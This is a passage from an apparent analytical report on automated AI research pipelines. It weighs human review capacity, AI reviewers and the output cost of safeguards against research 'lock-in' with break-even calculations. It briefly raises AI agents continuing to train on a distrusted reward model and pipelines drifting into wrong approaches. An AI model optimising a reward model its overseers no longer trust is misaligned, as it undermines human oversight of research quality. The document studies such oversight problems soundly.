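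Output falls to 28 papers a week if raters keep spending 2 hours on each rating. If they were pressed to keep judging 50 papers a week, they would have to cut each rating to about 57 minutes. The team's output figures would look unchanged, but the raters would be judging papers less carefully.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. They reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

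The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They note that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. A bad paper may be even harder to notice than bad code, because research often has no equivalent of a program that stops working.

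Conferences have had more success at finding reviewers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that reviewed submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but the number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. That could mean less careful reading, though a shorter review can be just as thorough.

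ICLR kept up with submissions partly by requiring each one to have an author registered as a reviewer. An automated pipeline can't do this, because adding agents doesn't add human reviewers. The people who run the agents may not be able to review the output fast enough either. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents broad research topics and within weeks had more results than they could check. They estimate a full review would take them months.

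More papers might also discourage reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a journal submission system where the acceptance rate for review invitations fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so total acceptances probably held steady.

Achim also models how AI could reduce the supply of reviewers by making research easier. Ambitious projects used to take a lot of effort, which helped editors tell strong researchers from weak ones. When AI reduces that effort, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and reviewers spend more of their time on work of little value. Reviewers who care about contributing to science then offer less time. This is a theoretical result, and it reverses if editors can observe quality directly. If it applied to a pipeline, the team could not count on keeping all 40 raters as the number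 of papers grew.

Automatic checks would relieve some of the pressure. Gan uses a simple formula for the share of work that gets checked when human capacity is short:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human hours available / human hours needed)

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do. Suppose the agents write 100 papers a week. If m is 0, adding the safeguards reduces the share of papers checked from 50% to 28%. If m is 0.2, the share falls from 60% to 42%. For tasks with clear criteria for success, such as checking formal proofs, m could be close to 1, and the safeguards would barely reduce output. They reduce output most on tasks without clear criteria, where the risk of lock-in is also greatest.

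### Rating a sample of the papers

Many pipelines would have people rate only a sample of the papers, to train a reward model that scores them all. In these pipelines, the safeguards reduce the number of human judgments used to train the reward model, but not the number of papers.

Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward models on batches of 1,000 comparisons. If each comparison takes 4 hours, the 40 raters would need 20 weeks to complete a batch without the safeguards and 36 weeks with them. The average comparison would then be 10 or 18 weeks old when training began. Both collection times exceed a 12-week retraining cycle, so the team would have to reuse old ratings or ask for quicker judgments, perhaps based on abstracts.

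With 28 comparisons a week instead of 50, the margin of error on any average is also about a third wider. The effect on the agents might be small, because the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Losing 44% of them would typically lower that ceiling by 3% to 6%. The formula does not account for ratings going out of date, so stale judgments may be the bigger problem.

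In either setting, the team could avoid the pause by running the old and new reward models side by side. When people judge every paper, this raises output from 28.0 to 30.3 papers a week. A pause wastes 175 hours of rating time, worth $26,250 at $150 an hour, so running both models makes sense if the extra computing costs less than that. Running both would be a poor choice after an alarm, because agents would keep training on a model the team had just stopped trusting.

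### Can AI reviews replace some of the ratings?

If an AI review replaced one of the two human ratings, the pipeline could judge 48 papers a week with all five safeguards in place. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers some support for this substitution. It reports that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer left the variety of criticisms nearly unchanged, but a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms a human panel made.

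Listing criticisms is easier than deciding how much they matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviews mentioned the flaws that human experts considered most damning but gave them about the same weight as minor ones. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Newer models may be stricter.

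Checking also seems to go better when people stay in charge of it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams assisted by AI scored 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. An AI reviewer might also share the agents' blind spots, as AI-written dissents might.

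Another option is to read fewer papers in full. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* simulates a conference in which an AI system first rejects unready papers, authors then rank short summaries of the rest, and reviewers read only the finalists (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). In the simulation, this cut expert time per submission by 43%, from 6 hours to 3.4, and selected good papers more reliably than giving every paper three full reviews.

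The saving is almost the same as the loss from the five safeguards. But the simulation assumes ranking a summary is about as reliable as one full review, and it counts any taste that all readers share as quality, so it can't show whether the system would resist lock-in. Summaries might make lock-in more likely, because readers with little information could favour familiar ideas.

### How likely must lock-in be to justify the loss?

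Losing 44% of output may still be better than working for years on the wrong approach. Suppose the pipeline runs for five years, and lock-in would make its work worthless for four of them. For instance, it might drop ambitious interpretability research after the first year and pursue a pragmatic method that later fails. Let p be the chance of lock-in without safeguards, L the share of output lost to the safeguards, and k the share of the risk that remains with them.

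Measured against a pipeline with no safeguards and no lock-in, the expected useful output is 1 − 0.8p without safeguards and (1 − L)(1 − 0.8kp) with them. The two are equal when

p = L / (0.8 × (1 − k(1 − L)))

The safeguards are worthwhile if lock-in is more likely than this.

| Safeguards | Output lost | Break-even chance if they remove all the risk | Break-even chance if they remove half the risk |
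|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor papers only | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Anchor papers and held-out judges | 21% | 27% | 44% |
| All five | 44% | 55% | 76% |

No study has measured any of these probabilities, or how much of the risk each safeguard removes. Anchors alone would probably remove less risk than all five safeguards together, so the rows are not a ranking. But the table shows that the full set is hard to justify on output alone unless lock-in is more likely than not. A team that thinks the chance is about 25% would do better to start with the safeguards that reduce output least, and add others only if it expects them to remove much more of the risk.

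The case for safeguards is stronger if mistaken research does harm, as Bowkis and colleagues fear it could in alignment. If every misleading paper cancelled out the value of one good paper, all the break-even chances in the table would halve, to 28% and 38% for all five safeguards. If misleading papers led a developer to release a dangerous system, the harm could be far greater, and a much smaller chance of lock-in would justify the lost research output.

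Lost output can be dangerous too. A year's work takes about 21 months at the slower rate, so a safety method might be finished after the system it was meant for. This is a reason to choose safeguards that take little time, or to hire more people.

Hiring looks better than accepting the loss if suitable experts exist. The 28 extra raters would cost about $5.5 million over five years. If the whole programme costs $10 million a year, four wasted years would cost $40 million. The raters are then worth hiring if the chance of lock-in is above 14%, or above 27% if the safeguards remove only half the risk. These thresholds could be lower for a pipeline that rates only a sample. If the safeguards reduce its useful output by 5%, they would be 6% and 12%.
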